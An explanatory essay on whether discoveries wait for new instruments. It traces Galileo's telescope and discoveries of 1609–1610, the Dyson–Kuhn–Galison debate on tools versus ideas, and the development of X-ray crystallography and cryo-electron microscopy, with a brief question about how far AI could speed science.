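# How new scientific instruments open up families of discoveries, and whether AI can speed up their making

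## What does it mean to say that a discovery waited for an instrument?

A scientific instrument is a device or repeatable laboratory method for observing, measuring or manipulating something. By this definition, telescopes and microscopes are instruments, and so is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a procedure for copying a chosen stretch of DNA millions of times. New instruments have often preceded a run of discoveries. Astronomers who pointed the first telescopes at the sky soon found moons around Jupiter. After physicists learned to work out the positions of atoms in a crystal from the pattern of X-rays it scatters, chemists and biologists used the method to determine the shapes of many molecules.

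People often say in such cases that the discovery had been waiting for the instrument. They usually mean that the discovery would have come earlier if someone had built the instrument earlier. That is sometimes true, but the discoverer's use of the instrument is not enough to show it.

### Some terms

A *gate* is an instrument without which researchers could not, in practice, have made a whole group of discoveries. It is like the only bridge to an island. A strong swimmer might cross without it, but nobody will build a town there by swimming. An *enabling component* is a part, material or technique that an instrument needs to work, such as a detector or an enzyme. Inventors could sketch an electric bicycle long before anyone could sell many, because one that people want to ride needs a light battery.

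An instrument's *resolution* is the smallest detail it can distinguish, and its *sensitivity* is the weakest signal it can tell from noise. At night, the two headlights of a distant car look like one light because the eye is sensitive enough to see them but lacks the resolution to separate them. A whisper at a loud party is hard to hear because of limited sensitivity. The sound reaches the ear, but the ear can't tell it from the chatter.

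The remaining terms concern time. *Lag* is the time between the first working version of an instrument and a discovery made with it. If someone buys a newly invented metal detector in March and digs up a Roman coin in June, the lag is three months, not counting the years the inventor spent on the detector. A *serial step* cannot begin until an earlier step has finished, so adding workers does not remove the wait. The *critical path* is the longest chain of serial steps in a project, and its length is the shortest time the project can take. For a roast dinner, the critical path might be two hours, with 15 minutes to heat the oven, 90 to roast the chicken and 15 to rest it. The potatoes take one hour and cook alongside. Extra cooks could peel the potatoes sooner, but dinner would not be ready any earlier. A smaller chicken would shorten the critical path because it roasts faster.

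### Three ways an instrument opens a field

The most dramatic way is to detect a kind of signal that nobody has detected before. In November 1895 the physicist Wilhelm Röntgen was studying cathode rays, the beams produced by an electric discharge in an evacuated glass tube, when he noticed a chemically coated screen glowing some distance from his shielded apparatus. According to the historian Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Röntgen then spent seven hectic weeks establishing that the cause travelled in straight lines, cast shadows and was not deflected by magnets. The screen had responded to X-rays, a form of radiation that no one knew existed.

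More often, the signal is already familiar and the instrument passes a threshold of resolution or sensitivity. People had always seen starlight, but the telescope collected more of it and separated finer detail. This progress tends to come in jumps even when the engineering improves smoothly. A security camera can get steadily sharper and still be useless for reading number plates, then read nearly all of them after a fairly small further improvement.

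An instrument can also make a known measurement cheap enough to repeat in bulk. DNA sequencing, which reads the order of the chemical letters in a genome, is the best-known case. Biologists could read short stretches of DNA for decades before they could afford to compare the genomes of thousands of people. In particle physics, detectors differed in how many events they could record. The historian Peter Galison (1999), in *What can particle physicists count on?*, an outline of his book *Image and Logic* (1997), describes one tradition of detectors that photographed particle tracks, from the cloud chamber to the bubble chamber, and another that produced counts, beginning with the Geiger counter. David Gooding, writing in the same symposium, says that physicists got either detailed pictures of very few events or statistics on large numbers of them. The two traditions merged only in the last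 quarter of the twentieth century.

The definition of a gate includes the words "in practice" because a method may already exist but be too slow for a discovery that needs ten thousand measurements.

### Necessary, sufficient, or the last thing missing

An instrument was *necessary* for a discovery if nobody could have made the discovery without it. It was *sufficient* if any competent user who had it would have made the discovery. It was the *last thing missing* if everything else the discovery needed was in place before the instrument arrived. A car key, for example, is necessary for driving but not sufficient, and it is the last thing missing only when the car has fuel and a driver is ready.

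We can distinguish these claims by using dates. Let *I* be the year in which a suitable instrument first works, and *O* the year in which the last of the other requirements (the question, the theory, the skill and the willingness to look) is met. The earliest possible date for the discovery is the later of the two, *T* = max(*I*, *O*). If *I* is 1930 and *O* is 1900, the discovery waited thirty years for the instrument, and an instrument ten years earlier would have made the discovery possible ten years earlier. If *I* is 1900 and *O* is 1930, an earlier instrument would have made no difference, even though the discovery required one. Of these claims, only the claim that the instrument was the last thing missing implies that progress was waiting for it.

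The discovery of X-rays shows how easily a necessary instrument can be mistaken for the last thing missing. Röntgen could not have found X-rays without his cathode-ray tube. But Kuhn points out that laboratories all over Europe had cathode-ray equipment by the 1890s, and some of them must have been producing X-rays for years without anyone knowing it. At least one other investigator had seen the glow X-rays caused but did not pursue it, and William Crookes, a British chemist and physicist, had been puzzling over fogged photographic plates. Röntgen made the discovery in November 1895 because he took the glow seriously. The telescope may not have been enough by itself either. According to *Science and instruments*, a study of its early use, it was unclear at the start of the seventeenth century how anyone could use one to learn something new about the world.

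An established procedure can hide a discovery. The eighteenth-century chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both tested the gas later called oxygen with the standard check on the "goodness" of air. They mixed two volumes of the gas with one of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what remained. Ordinary air left about one volume. The new gas left nearly the same amount, so both men took it for a kind of air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing remained.

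*Postmature scientific discovery?* (Zuckerman and Lederberg, 1986) is the most useful source for testing whether the instrument was really the obstacle. In it, the sociologist of science Harriet Zuckerman and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg call a discovery *postmature* if, looking back, scientists could have made it earlier with the methods then available, understood it, and appreciated its implications. Their example is an experiment from 1946, in which Lederberg and Edward Tatum showed that bacteria can exchange and recombine genes. They estimate that it was feasible in principle by 1908. In the terms above, *I* was 1908 and *O* was close to 1946, because bacteriologists took it for granted that bacteria reproduce only by splitting in two.

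The case is less clear than the 38-year gap suggests. Zuckerman and Lederberg acknowledge that any such judgement is conjecture made in hindsight, and they report that the 1946 technique reveals recombination in only about one strain in twenty of the bacterium they used. Someone who had tried in 1908 might well have picked the wrong strain and given up. Still, the test is a good one, and it can also identify discoveries that did wait for an instrument. In those cases, scientists already had the question and would have understood the answer, and lacked only the technical means.

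Some advances needed no new apparatus. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) gives randomised clinical trials and experimental economics as examples of ideas that people could have had much earlier. An instrument can also come late because nobody has thought of combining components that have all been available for years. The discoveries it makes possible still depend on the instrument, but the missing idea caused the delay. This makes it harder to separate tools from ideas, and it matters a good deal for what AI could speed up.

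The time between an instrument first working and the discoveries made with it is a rough check on whether the instrument was the last thing missing. If it was, the discoveries should follow soon, and a lag of decades suggests that something else was still missing.

### Dyson, Kuhn and Galison

A well-known starting point for the argument over tools and ideas is the physicist Freeman Dyson's *Imagined Worlds* (1997). Dyson counted seven concept-driven revolutions in the past five hundred years and about twenty tool-driven ones. The seven were quantum mechanics and six that he linked with Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud and Einstein. He complained that Kuhn's book had misled a generation of students and historians into thinking that concepts drive all scientific revolutions. In a talk that Rickard reprints in *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*, Dyson gives the same figures and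 adds that a new concept explains old things in new ways, while a new tool turns up new things that need explaining.

Dyson's ratio of twenty to seven is best taken as an experienced physicist's impression. Nobody can check the count, because he named only two of the twenty, Galileo's telescope and the use of X-ray diffraction to find the structure of large biological molecules, and said in the talk that he would not attempt a complete list. It is also unclear what to count, and *Against revolutions* even argues that a revolution is the wrong category of event for telling the history of science. Systematic counts of discoveries are a better guide to frequency because they start from lists that others can inspect. But even a perfect count of revolutions could show that tools were prominent in many of them, and perhaps necessary, without showing that anyone had been held up for lack of the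 tool.

Dyson was also unfair to Kuhn, at least in part. Kuhn's subject was the *paradigm*, the shared theory, methods and model solutions within which the scientists of a field ordinarily work, but he also discussed apparatus. He wrote that the results that lead to novelty could not occur without special equipment, and that even with it, novelty usually emerges only for someone who knows precisely what to expect and can therefore recognise that something has gone wrong. This is close to saying that instruments are necessary but not sufficient. He traced the trouble in chemistry before Lavoisier partly to the air pump and the balance. As chemists captured gases and weighed things more often, they found more and more substances that gained weight when roasted, which was hard to reconcile with the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. Kuhn's chapters cover oxygen, X-rays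 and Copernican astronomy, so Dyson was also wrong to say that Kuhn built his idea on the single example of quantum mechanics.

Dyson has a better case on emphasis. Kuhn held that single discoveries like that of X-rays did not cause the largest shifts, such as the Newtonian or the Einsteinian. He looked for their origin in the persistent failure of existing theories to solve their own puzzles.

Galison (1988) proposes in *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor* that physics has three layers, theory, experiment and instruments, each with its own partly independent history. He rejects two earlier views. By his account, philosophers of the 1920s saw observation as a continuous foundation on which theories rise and fall, while Kuhn's generation held that when a theory breaks, observation breaks with it. Galison compares his three layers to courses of brick. A mason staggers the joints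 because a wall whose joints line up will crack along them. Physics likewise holds together through a change of theory because the instruments, or the experimental habits, continue through it. No single practice has to survive every upheaval. Galison writes elsewhere that it is enough that for each change some sphere of practice may continue unbroken.

He says he does not want to replace the older views with technological determinism, and he gives examples of experiment moving ahead with little help from theory, and of theory doing so with little help from experiment. High-temperature superconductors lose all electrical resistance at temperatures theorists had thought too high. In the first years of research on them, experimenters pushed ahead with almost no guidance from theorists. String theorists in the 1980s worked with no clear prospect of an experiment to test their ideas.

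Galison reads Kuhn as assuming that breaks in theory and breaks in experiment coincide. Kuhn's account of X-rays does not fit that reading very well. He says that the discovery forced physicists to redo finished work and shield familiar apparatus, but played no part in any obvious upheaval of theory for at least a decade. The three men perhaps disagree less than the polemics suggest. Dyson (2012) later took a milder view, writing that Kuhn's account broadly fits the first half of the twentieth century and Galison's the second, and that a complete picture needs both.

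If Galison is right that the layers move on separate schedules, no general law determines which is ready last, so each case has to be examined separately. The answer matters in practice now that AI systems can produce hypotheses and analyse data far faster than people can. Suppose a project needs seven years to make an instrument and then three years of thinking and analysis. If AI makes the thinking and analysis ten times faster, the project still takes 7.3 years. But if the instrument already exists and nobody has asked the right question, as with bacterial recombination, the same AI might save decades. Forecasts that AI will compress a century of science into a decade therefore depend on which situation is more common, and on how much of the seven years spent making the instrument is thinking that a machine could do.

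## How did Galileo get from a spyglass to new worlds within a year?

In the summer of 1609 Galileo Galilei was a 45-year-old professor of mathematics at Padua, in the Venetian Republic, with no reputation as an astronomer. By the following March he had published a short book, *Sidereus Nuncius* ("Starry Messenger"), announcing mountains on the Moon, four moons circling Jupiter and many stars that nobody had seen before. He made these discoveries with a telescope, which others had invented and he had quickly improved.

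### From The Hague to Venice

The fullest modern account is a collection of essays by van Helden, Dupré and colleagues (2010), *The origins of the telescope*. The first firm date in it is 25 September 1608, when officials in the Dutch province of Zeeland wrote to the government in The Hague recommending Hans Lipperhey, a spectacle maker with a device whose lenses made distant things look close. Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* dates his patent application to 2 October. Museo Galileo's *News about Early Spyglasses* dates it to 25 September, probably because of the letter. Lipperhey did not get his patent. Jacob Metius applied for one within weeks, and the government could see that the device was easy to copy.

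By the spring of 1609 Parisians could buy a spyglass, and in May a Frenchman offered one to the Duke of Fuentes in Milan. Galileo later claimed that he had worked out the design in a night from a rumour alone. He reasoned that one lens could not be enough, because a concave lens shrinks things and a convex lens enlarges but blurs them, so he tried the two together. Mario Biagioli, in the volume by van Helden and colleagues, doubts that Galileo had only a rumour to work from. On 21 July Galileo's friend Paolo Sarpi, a Venetian theologian, wrote that a spyglass had reached Italy, and Galileo was probably in Venice at about that time. Biagioli concludes that Galileo had at least heard a detailed description, and dates his first telescope to about 22 July.

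Historians usually infer from contemporary spectacle lenses that this first telescope magnified about three times. Zik and Hon (2013), in *Galileo's Knowledge of Optics and the Functioning of the Telescope*, put the limit for such lenses at about three, while Albert van Helden calculates three or four for a similar spyglass. The dates after that are firmer. On 21 August Galileo took Venetian dignitaries up the bell tower of St Mark's with an instrument that magnified eight or nine times. Three days later he presented it to the Senate, which doubled his salary and gave him his post for life. In October he seems to have shown the Moon to the Grand Duke of Tuscany at about tenfold magnification. He had a twentyfold telescope by November, and by early January he had one sharp enough to observe the planets. *Sidereus Nuncius* came off the press in Venice in mid-March 1610.

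### How two lenses magnify

The lens at the far end of the tube, the *objective*, is convex, or thicker in the middle than at the edge. It bends the rays from a distant point so that they would meet behind it, at a distance called the focal length, *F*. The lens at the near end, the *eyepiece*, is concave. Galileo placed it a little in front of the meeting point, where it spreads the converging rays until they run parallel and the eye can focus them.

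Suppose a planet takes up a small angle *a* in the sky, measured in radians. The objective alone would form an image of height *F* × *a*. Through an eyepiece of focal length *f* (ignoring the minus sign that opticians give to concave lenses), the eye sees that height under the angle *F* × *a* / *f*. The magnification is the second angle divided by the first:

*M* = *F* / *f*

The lenses sit *F* − *f* apart, so for a given tube length a stronger eyepiece means more magnification.

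One of Galileo's two surviving telescopes, held in Florence, has an objective with a focal length of 980 mm and an eyepiece with one of 47.5 mm, according to the museum's page *Galileo's telescope* (IMSS, 2008). It therefore magnifies 980 / 47.5 = 20.6 times, and its lenses should be 980 − 47.5 = 932.5 mm apart. In January 1610, Jupiter was about 45 arcseconds wide (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), so this telescope would have made it look half as wide as the full Moon looks to the naked eye.

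IMSS notes elsewhere that the present eyepiece is a nineteenth-century replacement, so the calculation doesn't prove what the telescope's magnification was in 1610. But Galileo himself gave a magnification of twenty in a letter of 7 January. *A quantitative analysis of Galilei's observations of Jupiter satellites* (Longhin, 2025) puts it at about thirty, which is hard to reconcile with the letter.

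The objective is 37 mm wide, but Galileo covered all except the central 15 mm. Hand-ground lenses were most accurate near the middle, and light passing through the rim blurred the image. Even a perfectly spherical lens focuses light from its rim at a different point from light near its centre. Covering the rim removes the worst of the blur, much as squinting helps short-sighted people see better. The 15 mm opening admits only about a sixth of the light that the whole lens would, but for a bright planet the sharper image was worth the loss of light.

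Galileo's telescopes were probably not the only ones with such a cover before the end of 1610, though Zik and Hon say they were. The Neapolitan scholar Giambattista della Porta sketched an ordinary spyglass in August 1609, and van Helden takes a small circle in the drawing to be a narrow opening about 1 cm across. Still, the reason for the cover was not common knowledge. In December 1610 Christoph Clavius, the senior mathematician at the Jesuits' college in Rome, wrote to ask Galileo why he used such large lenses and then covered most of each one.

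### Making lenses that nobody sold

Spectacle makers could sell uneven lenses because a wearer looks through only a few millimetres of the lens at a time, but a telescope uses the whole opening at once. Spectacle makers also had little reason to grind very weak convex lenses. Their weakest had focal lengths of roughly 50 to 70 cm, too short for a twentyfold telescope unless the eyepiece was extremely strong.

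Galileo had to learn to make his own lenses. A shopping list from that winter includes mirror glass, artillery balls for grinding concave surfaces, metal or stone bowls for grinding convex ones, polishing powder, pitch and felt. He started with wide pieces of glass because the middle of a large surface was easier to shape accurately. He made 60 to 100 objective lenses over perhaps eight months and judged only a handful good enough to show what he had discovered.

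He couldn't avoid that waste by inspecting the glass more carefully. Giuseppe Molesini, who has tested seventeenth-century lenses, explains in the volume by van Helden and colleagues that faint swirls in the glass showed up only when the maker mounted the finished lens and looked through it. To test magnification, Galileo fixed two circles to a wall, one twenty times as wide as the other, and looked at the small one through the telescope with one eye and at the large one directly with the other. If they appeared the same size, the telescope magnified twenty times.

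Historians disagree about whether he had a theory to guide him. The usual view is that he extended the craft of the spectacle makers by trial and error. Zik and Hon object that this would have led him to pair an ordinary eyepiece with weaker and weaker objectives, and that a telescope magnifying nine times would then have been at least 1.6 metres long. The one he showed in Venice was about 60 cm long. From its length and magnification, they calculate that its objective had a focal length of about 663 mm, which a spectacle shop could have supplied, and its eyepiece one of about 73 mm, which made it far stronger than usual. They infer that he calculated which lenses he needed.

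Their calculation is good evidence about the lenses but weaker evidence about how Galileo chose them. Anyone who kept trying stronger eyepieces would have seen the image grow, without needing any theory. We also have no calculation in Galileo's handwriting. The astronomer Johannes Kepler published the first theoretical explanation of the telescope in 1611, after the main discoveries, and even he gave no rule for how far apart to set the lenses.

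### What each discovery needed

| Discovery | Date | Magnification | What else the observer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief on the Moon | Autumn 1609 | About 10 for a first look, 20 for detail | An eye for what the shifting shadows meant |
| Unseen stars, including those that make up the Milky Way | Winter 1609–10 | Very little | Mainly more light, and patience in mapping |
| Jupiter's moons | January 1610 | About 20 | A sharp image, a firm mount and several nights |
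| Phases of Venus | Late 1610 | About 15 | A sharp image, and time for Venus to move |
| Sunspots | 1610–12 | Very little | A way to look at the Sun without pain |

Seeing faint stars took so little magnification that a newsletter printed in The Hague in October 1608 already mentioned them. Sunspots could be seen without a telescope. Kepler had seen one by projecting the Sun's image through a small hole, but he mistook it for Mercury.

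Jupiter's moons were much harder to discover. Galileo had looked at Jupiter with an earlier telescope and not noticed them. On 7 January 1610 he saw three small stars in a line with the planet, two on one side and one on the other. The next night all three were to the west, as if Jupiter had moved east past them, although it should have been moving west. After a cloudy night on the 9th, he saw only two on the 10th, both to the east. By the 11th he had concluded that the stars were travelling around Jupiter, and on the 13th, after fixing the telescope more firmly, he recorded a fourth.

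On the 8th Galileo missed Callisto, the outermost moon. Van Helden blames the narrow field of view, and the figures support this. The Florence telescope shows a patch of sky 15 arcminutes wide, half the width of our Moon. With Jupiter in the centre, the view extends 7.5 arcminutes to each side, but Callisto can be a little over 9 arcminutes from Jupiter. Longhin suspects that Galileo was not yet paying close attention, which may also be true.

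Longhin compared 64 of Galileo's sketches with modern calculations and found 33 times he failed to record a potentially visible moon. Seventeen involved Io, the innermost of the four, and nearly all happened because the moon was too close to Jupiter's glare. A steady pair of modern tenfold binoculars will show the moons, so magnification wasn't the only obstacle. The images in Galileo's earlier telescopes were probably too blurred and shaky.

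### The instrument or the man?

Other people also had telescopes. The English mathematician Thomas Harriot drew the Moon through a telescope that magnified six times in early August 1609, almost four months before Galileo began his series of Moon drawings, but he did not publish. Galileo's later telescope was much better, and he had also learned from painters how light and shadow reveal a solid shape, so comparing the two men doesn't show how much depended on Galileo himself and how much on his telescope.

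Simon Marius, an astronomer in the German town of Ansbach, is a closer match. He had a telescope by the summer of 1609 and later claimed he first saw Jupiter's moons that November. He dated his first written record to 29 December 1609 in the Julian calendar. That is 8 January 1610 in the calendar Galileo used, one day after Galileo's first sighting. *Galileo, Ignoramus* (2021) accepts the date and argues that merely looking hardly makes Galileo the father of modern science.

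The date is less certain than that. Marius did not publish his book on the moons until 1614, and historians consider his original observing diaries lost, according to *Sunspot numbers based on historic records in the 1610s* (2016), which accepts his claim. *Did Simon Marius observe Jupiter's satellites on January 8, 1610?* (2020) recounts that Galileo thought Marius had probably never seen the moons at all. Galileo was surely wrong about that. *How Marius Was Right and Galileo Was Wrong* (2009) cites work showing that Marius obtained better orbital periods for the moons than Galileo did. Marius is unlikely to have managed that without observing the moons himself, but he could have made those observations after reading Galileo's book.

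Sunspots are the best evidence that the instrument mattered more than Galileo did. Harriot saw them in December 1610, and Johannes Fabricius, the Jesuit astronomer Christoph Scheiner and Galileo all observed them in 1611, though Galileo's first recorded observation dates from February 1612. Without Galileo, astronomers would have learned about sunspots at about the same time.

I think good telescopes probably made these discoveries almost certain within a few years, and Galileo brought several of them forward by making good telescopes first. A good enough telescope was the last thing needed to discover Jupiter's moons, and he found them within days of finishing one. Major discoveries also ran out quickly. Van Helden finds only minor ones after the summer of 1611, such as Marius's sighting of the Andromeda nebula in 1612, until telescopes with convex eyepieces brought higher magnification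 in the 1640s.

### Getting other people to see

In April 1610 Galileo took his telescope to Bologna, where his rival Giovanni Antonio Magini had invited guests to try it. Galileo recorded two of Jupiter's moons on the 24th and all four on the 25th. Some of the guests said they saw none. Magini called the moons an optical illusion, and his assistant Martin Horky published a scornful pamphlet.

The guests had only a few minutes each, which was not enough practice, so they may not have been stubborn. A beginner looking into such a telescope sees the inside of a tube with a small bright window at the end, and has to learn to look through the window. The view shifts whenever the eye moves, and even a pulse in the hand can shake it. The philosopher Cesare Cremonini, by contrast, refused to look at all.

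Kepler supported Galileo in a published letter dated 19 April, before he had seen Jupiter's moons. He later observed them with a telescope that Galileo had made, and published an account in 1611. His observations were better confirmation than the letter, but they were not fully independent, since a fault in Galileo's lenses might have caused both men to make the same error.

The Jesuits in Rome first tried their own telescopes, with little success. That autumn a friend of Galileo's reported that Clavius, the senior man among them, had said that if Galileo saw four new planets around Jupiter, he must have put them in the telescope. By December Clavius had seen the planets himself, and in January 1611 his colleagues confirmed the phases of Venus with a telescope that magnified thirty times. The Jesuits had no stake in Galileo's success, and Clavius had begun as a sceptic, so their agreement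 carried a good deal of weight.

### Why it went so fast

The parts were cheap, and three centuries of spectacle making had produced usable glass and ways to grind it. Galileo also made the telescopes he used. When Jupiter looked blurred, he could change the opening, swap the eyepiece or start polishing again the next morning, without having to explain the problem to a workshop and wait for a new lens.

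Galileo could also test a lens quickly, by pointing it at a planet on any clear night. Only about ten nights were cloudy in the two months he spent watching Jupiter. He said he built his second telescope within six days of the first. The physicist Evangelista Torricelli, a later and more practised lens maker, reported making six objective lenses in about eight days, two of them good. At that pace, a maker could learn from dozens of failures in a year.

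Galileo took longer to discover the phases of Venus because he had to wait for the planet to move along its orbit, and a better telescope would not have shortened the wait. In May 1610 Venus was on the far side of the Sun, where its disc looks small and nearly full. It did not reach its half-moon shape until the middle of December, and he needed to see the shape change to know that Venus was circling the Sun.

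## How did X-ray crystallography and cryo-electron microscopy reveal the structures of molecules?

X-ray crystallography and cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) have supplied most of the measured shapes of proteins. Unlike Galileo's telescope, whose parts he could buy or make, both needed parts and methods that nobody had when work on them began. The first X-ray picture of a protein came in 1958, 46 years after the first X-ray scattering pattern from a crystal. Cryo-EM, which images frozen molecules with a beam of electrons, took almost 40 years to progress from frozen protein crystals to detailed structures of proteins that nobody had crystallised.

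Both instruments work at the scale of the ångström (Å), one ten-billionth of a metre. Two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. Visible light has wavelengths of roughly 4,000 to 7,500 Å, far too long for an ordinary microscope to separate atoms. X-rays and fast electrons have short enough wavelengths.

### How a crystal scatters X-rays

A single molecule scatters X-rays too weakly to measure. A crystal holds billions of copies of the molecule in a regular array, and *Protein Crystallography in Vaccine Research and Development* explains that this arrangement magnifies the signal. In 1912 Walter Friedrich, Paul Knipping and Max Laue found that X-rays passing through a crystal produce a pattern of separate spots.

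The young physicist William Lawrence Bragg soon worked out why. He treated the crystal as a stack of layers that each reflect a little of the beam. A wave that reflects from the second layer travels further than one that reflects from the first. If the extra distance is a whole number of wavelengths, the two waves leave in step and reinforce each other. At other angles the waves from the many layers cancel. Bragg's law gives the angles at which they reinforce:

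*n*λ = 2*d* sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between layers, θ is the angle between the beam and the layers, and *n* is a whole number. Measuring the angle lets us calculate a distance too small to measure with a ruler. Suppose we shine X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 Å on table salt and find a strong reflection at 15.85°, with *n* = 1. The sine of that angle is 0.273, so *d* = 1.54 / (2 × 0.273) = 2.82 Å.

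In 1913 Lawrence Bragg and his father, William Henry Bragg, began working out the structures of salts and minerals. They proposed an arrangement of atoms, calculated the X-ray pattern it should produce and compared it with the one they measured. This worked because symmetry fixed nearly every atom's position. In pyrite and calcite, only one number remained to be found (Hendrickson, 2023, *Facing the phase problem*). A protein has thousands of atoms in no simple arrangement, so guessing its structure this way would be hopeless.

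### The phase problem

Crystallographers needed a way to calculate the image directly from the spots. Each spot comes from a wave with an *amplitude*, its height, and a *phase*, the position of its crests relative to those of the other waves. To rebuild the image, a crystallographer adds all the waves together, which requires the correct amplitude and phase for each one. But a detector records only brightness, which gives the amplitude and not the phase.

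In a light microscope, the lens recombines the scattered waves before anything records them, so information about their phases isn't lost. Hendrickson points out that no such lens exists for the X-rays used in crystallography.

In 1934 Arthur Patterson found that the squares of the amplitudes, without the phases, are enough to make a map of the distances between atoms. The map helps with a small molecule containing one heavy atom, because that atom stands out. But 1,000 atoms form about half a million pairs, and their distances overlap on the map. In proteins, crystallographers often could not pick out the heavy atoms, and even when they did, they could not calculate good enough phases from those atoms alone (Isaacs, 2016, *A history of experimental phasing in macromolecular crystallography*).

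### Crystals, then phases, then computing

Scientists had crystals of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, 72 years before Laue's experiment. Friedrich Ludwig Hünefeld's 1840 book, *Der Chemismus in der thierischen Organisation*, describes some that formed by accident from earthworm blood, according to *Protein crystallization*. In 1934 John Desmond Bernal and Dorothy Crowfoot got a detailed X-ray pattern from crystals of the digestive enzyme pepsin, which they had kept wet.

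Max Perutz began studying haemoglobin in Cambridge in 1937. At the time, nobody knew how to solve such a structure and many thought it impossible, according to *Optimism, Persistence, and Our Collective Crystal Ball*. His first X-ray pictures, from 1938, already showed some diffraction at 2 Å, according to *Protein crystallography and drug discovery*. That is enough detail to place most of a protein's atoms. He had good crystals and suitable X-rays, but solving the structure took another 22 years, and for most of that time he had no way to find the phases of the diffracted X-rays.

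James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953 without first determining the phases of the diffracted X-rays. They built a model to explain the clear patterns that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling had obtained from DNA fibres. They also used the known geometry of DNA's chemical parts and Erwin Chargaff's finding that two pairs of its four bases occur in matching amounts. Linus Pauling had used the same approach in 1951 for the helices within proteins. Model building suited DNA because a helix repeats a few parts, which leaves far fewer arrangements to try. The discovery required X-ray diffraction, which had existed for four decades, but it also relied on good fibre patterns and chemical clues that came much later.

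At about the same time, Perutz found a way to determine the phases. He attached mercury to haemoglobin at the same place in every molecule, leaving the crystal otherwise almost unchanged. Mercury has many electrons and scatters X-rays strongly, so some spots became brighter and others dimmer. Crystallographers can use these changes to locate the mercury, then calculate the phase of the wave it scatters and use that wave as a reference for finding the protein's phases.

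Suppose the protein's wave has amplitude 100 for some spot, and the mercury adds a wave of amplitude 20. The total is 120 if the two waves are exactly in step and 80 if they are exactly opposed. If the measured total is 110, the rule for adding waves gives 110² = 100² + 20² + 2 × 100 × 20 × cos Δ, where Δ is the difference in phase. So cos Δ is 0.425 and Δ is about 65°, but the protein's wave could be either 65° ahead of the mercury's or 65° behind it. Repeating the measurement with a second heavy atom in a different place usually shows which is correct.

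Chemists had compared crystals of simple salts called alums in this way since 1927. In 1954, Perutz and his colleagues showed that a few mercury atoms could measurably change the X-ray diffraction from a molecule as large as haemoglobin. The missing component was therefore partly an old idea that nobody had managed to apply to proteins.

In 1958, John Kendrew's group used five heavy-atom versions of myoglobin, a smaller relative of haemoglobin, to make the first map of a protein. Its resolution was 6 Å, enough to follow the folded chain but not to see atoms. The group worked out the phases by hand, which Hendrickson calls laborious and fraught. The number of spots needed grows with the cube of the resolution, so a map three times finer, at 2 Å, takes 27 times as many. Computing had become the next obstacle, which Kendrew's group overcame with Cambridge's early electronic computers.

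A more detailed myoglobin structure and the first haemoglobin structure appeared together in 1960. Kendrew and Perutz had expected orderly bundles of helices but found complicated folds, according to *Happy 100th, structural biology* (2025). Protein structures still remained rare for decades. Hendrickson notes that in the mid-1970s crystallographers could not yet make proteins to order in genetically modified cells and had no crystallography stations at synchrotrons, the particle accelerators that produce very bright X-rays. Both later became available, which probably explains much of the increase from 71 new crystal structures in 1989 to 1,960 in 1999.

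### Molecules that would not crystallise

Some proteins rarely form good crystals. Many membrane proteins are hard to handle outside the membrane, and large assemblies with moving parts vary slightly in shape, so they pack poorly into a crystal. X-ray crystallography does not work without a crystal, even with brighter X-rays and faster computers.

An electron microscope does not need a crystal. Klaholz calculates in *A discussion of cryo-EM terminology* (2026) that electrons at 300,000 volts have a wavelength of about 0.02 Å. Magnetic lenses can focus these electrons into an image, so the phases are not lost. But the vacuum inside the microscope dries out wet specimens, and the beam breaks chemical bonds. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Development of Cryo-Electron Microscopy* (2017), Ladislaus Marton anticipated the damage in 1934 and suggested cooling the specimen.

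Cryo-EM deals with both difficulties. The researcher spreads a solution of the molecule in a very thin film across the holes of a small grid, then plunges the grid into liquid ethane at about −190°C. The water cools too fast for its molecules to line up into ice crystals, so it becomes a glassy solid that keeps the dissolved molecules wet and holds them still. Ordinary ice would scatter the electrons strongly and might distort the specimen.

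The microscope then takes pictures with a beam weak enough to leave most of the structure intact. Each molecule, which microscopists call a *particle*, shows up as a faint smudge seen from an unknown direction. Software finds the smudges and estimates five numbers for each, two for its position and three for its orientation. It groups similar views, aligns and averages them, and combines the averages from different directions into a three-dimensional map. It can then compare every smudge with the map, correct the five numbers, and repeat the process.

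### Why averaging works

Researchers have known since the 1970s that the electron beam destroys a single molecule before one picture can supply enough information to determine its structure (Patwardhan, Henderson and Russo, 2025, *Extending the reach of single-particle cryoEM*). They therefore have to spread the damage over many copies of the molecule.

Say that at one point in the picture the molecule contributes a signal *s*, and the random noise has a typical size σ. If we add up *N* aligned pictures, the signal grows to *N* × *s*. The noise is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so much of it cancels, and its typical total is only √*N* × σ. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

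(*N* × *s*) / (√*N* × σ) = √*N* × (*s* / σ)

If the noise in one picture is ten times as strong as the signal, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.1. Averaging 100 pictures raises it to 1, and averaging 10,000 raises it to 10. Doubling the ratio takes four times as many pictures.

The formula assumes that the software has lined up the pictures correctly and that all the molecules have the same shape. If either assumption is wrong, the fine detail blurs first. Sorting the molecules by shape helps, but Subramaniam, Kühlbrandt and Henderson (2026) warn in *Cryo-EM* that researchers can then mistake noise for a real difference in shape.

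Patwardhan and colleagues cite estimates that about 1,000 perfect pictures of a rigid molecule would give a resolution of around 3 Å. In practice, researchers average pictures of hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies, because detectors and lenses are imperfect and many copies are ruined before they are imaged, often by touching the surface of the water film. Some final maps use only one in a thousand of the copies imaged.

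### Forty years of separate progress

In 1974 Kenneth Taylor and Robert Glaeser froze thin crystals of the enzyme catalase and recorded electron diffraction at a resolution finer than 3 Å. The cold kept the water from evaporating and let the protein withstand a larger dose of electrons. No damaging ice formed in these crystals, probably because of how the water interacted with the protein, but a plain solution lacked this protection.

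Joachim Frank had meanwhile begun developing image-processing software before anyone could prepare the ideal specimen. From 1975 he and his colleagues developed ways to line up faint, noisy images, and in 1981 he and Marin van Heel published a method for sorting them by view and shape.

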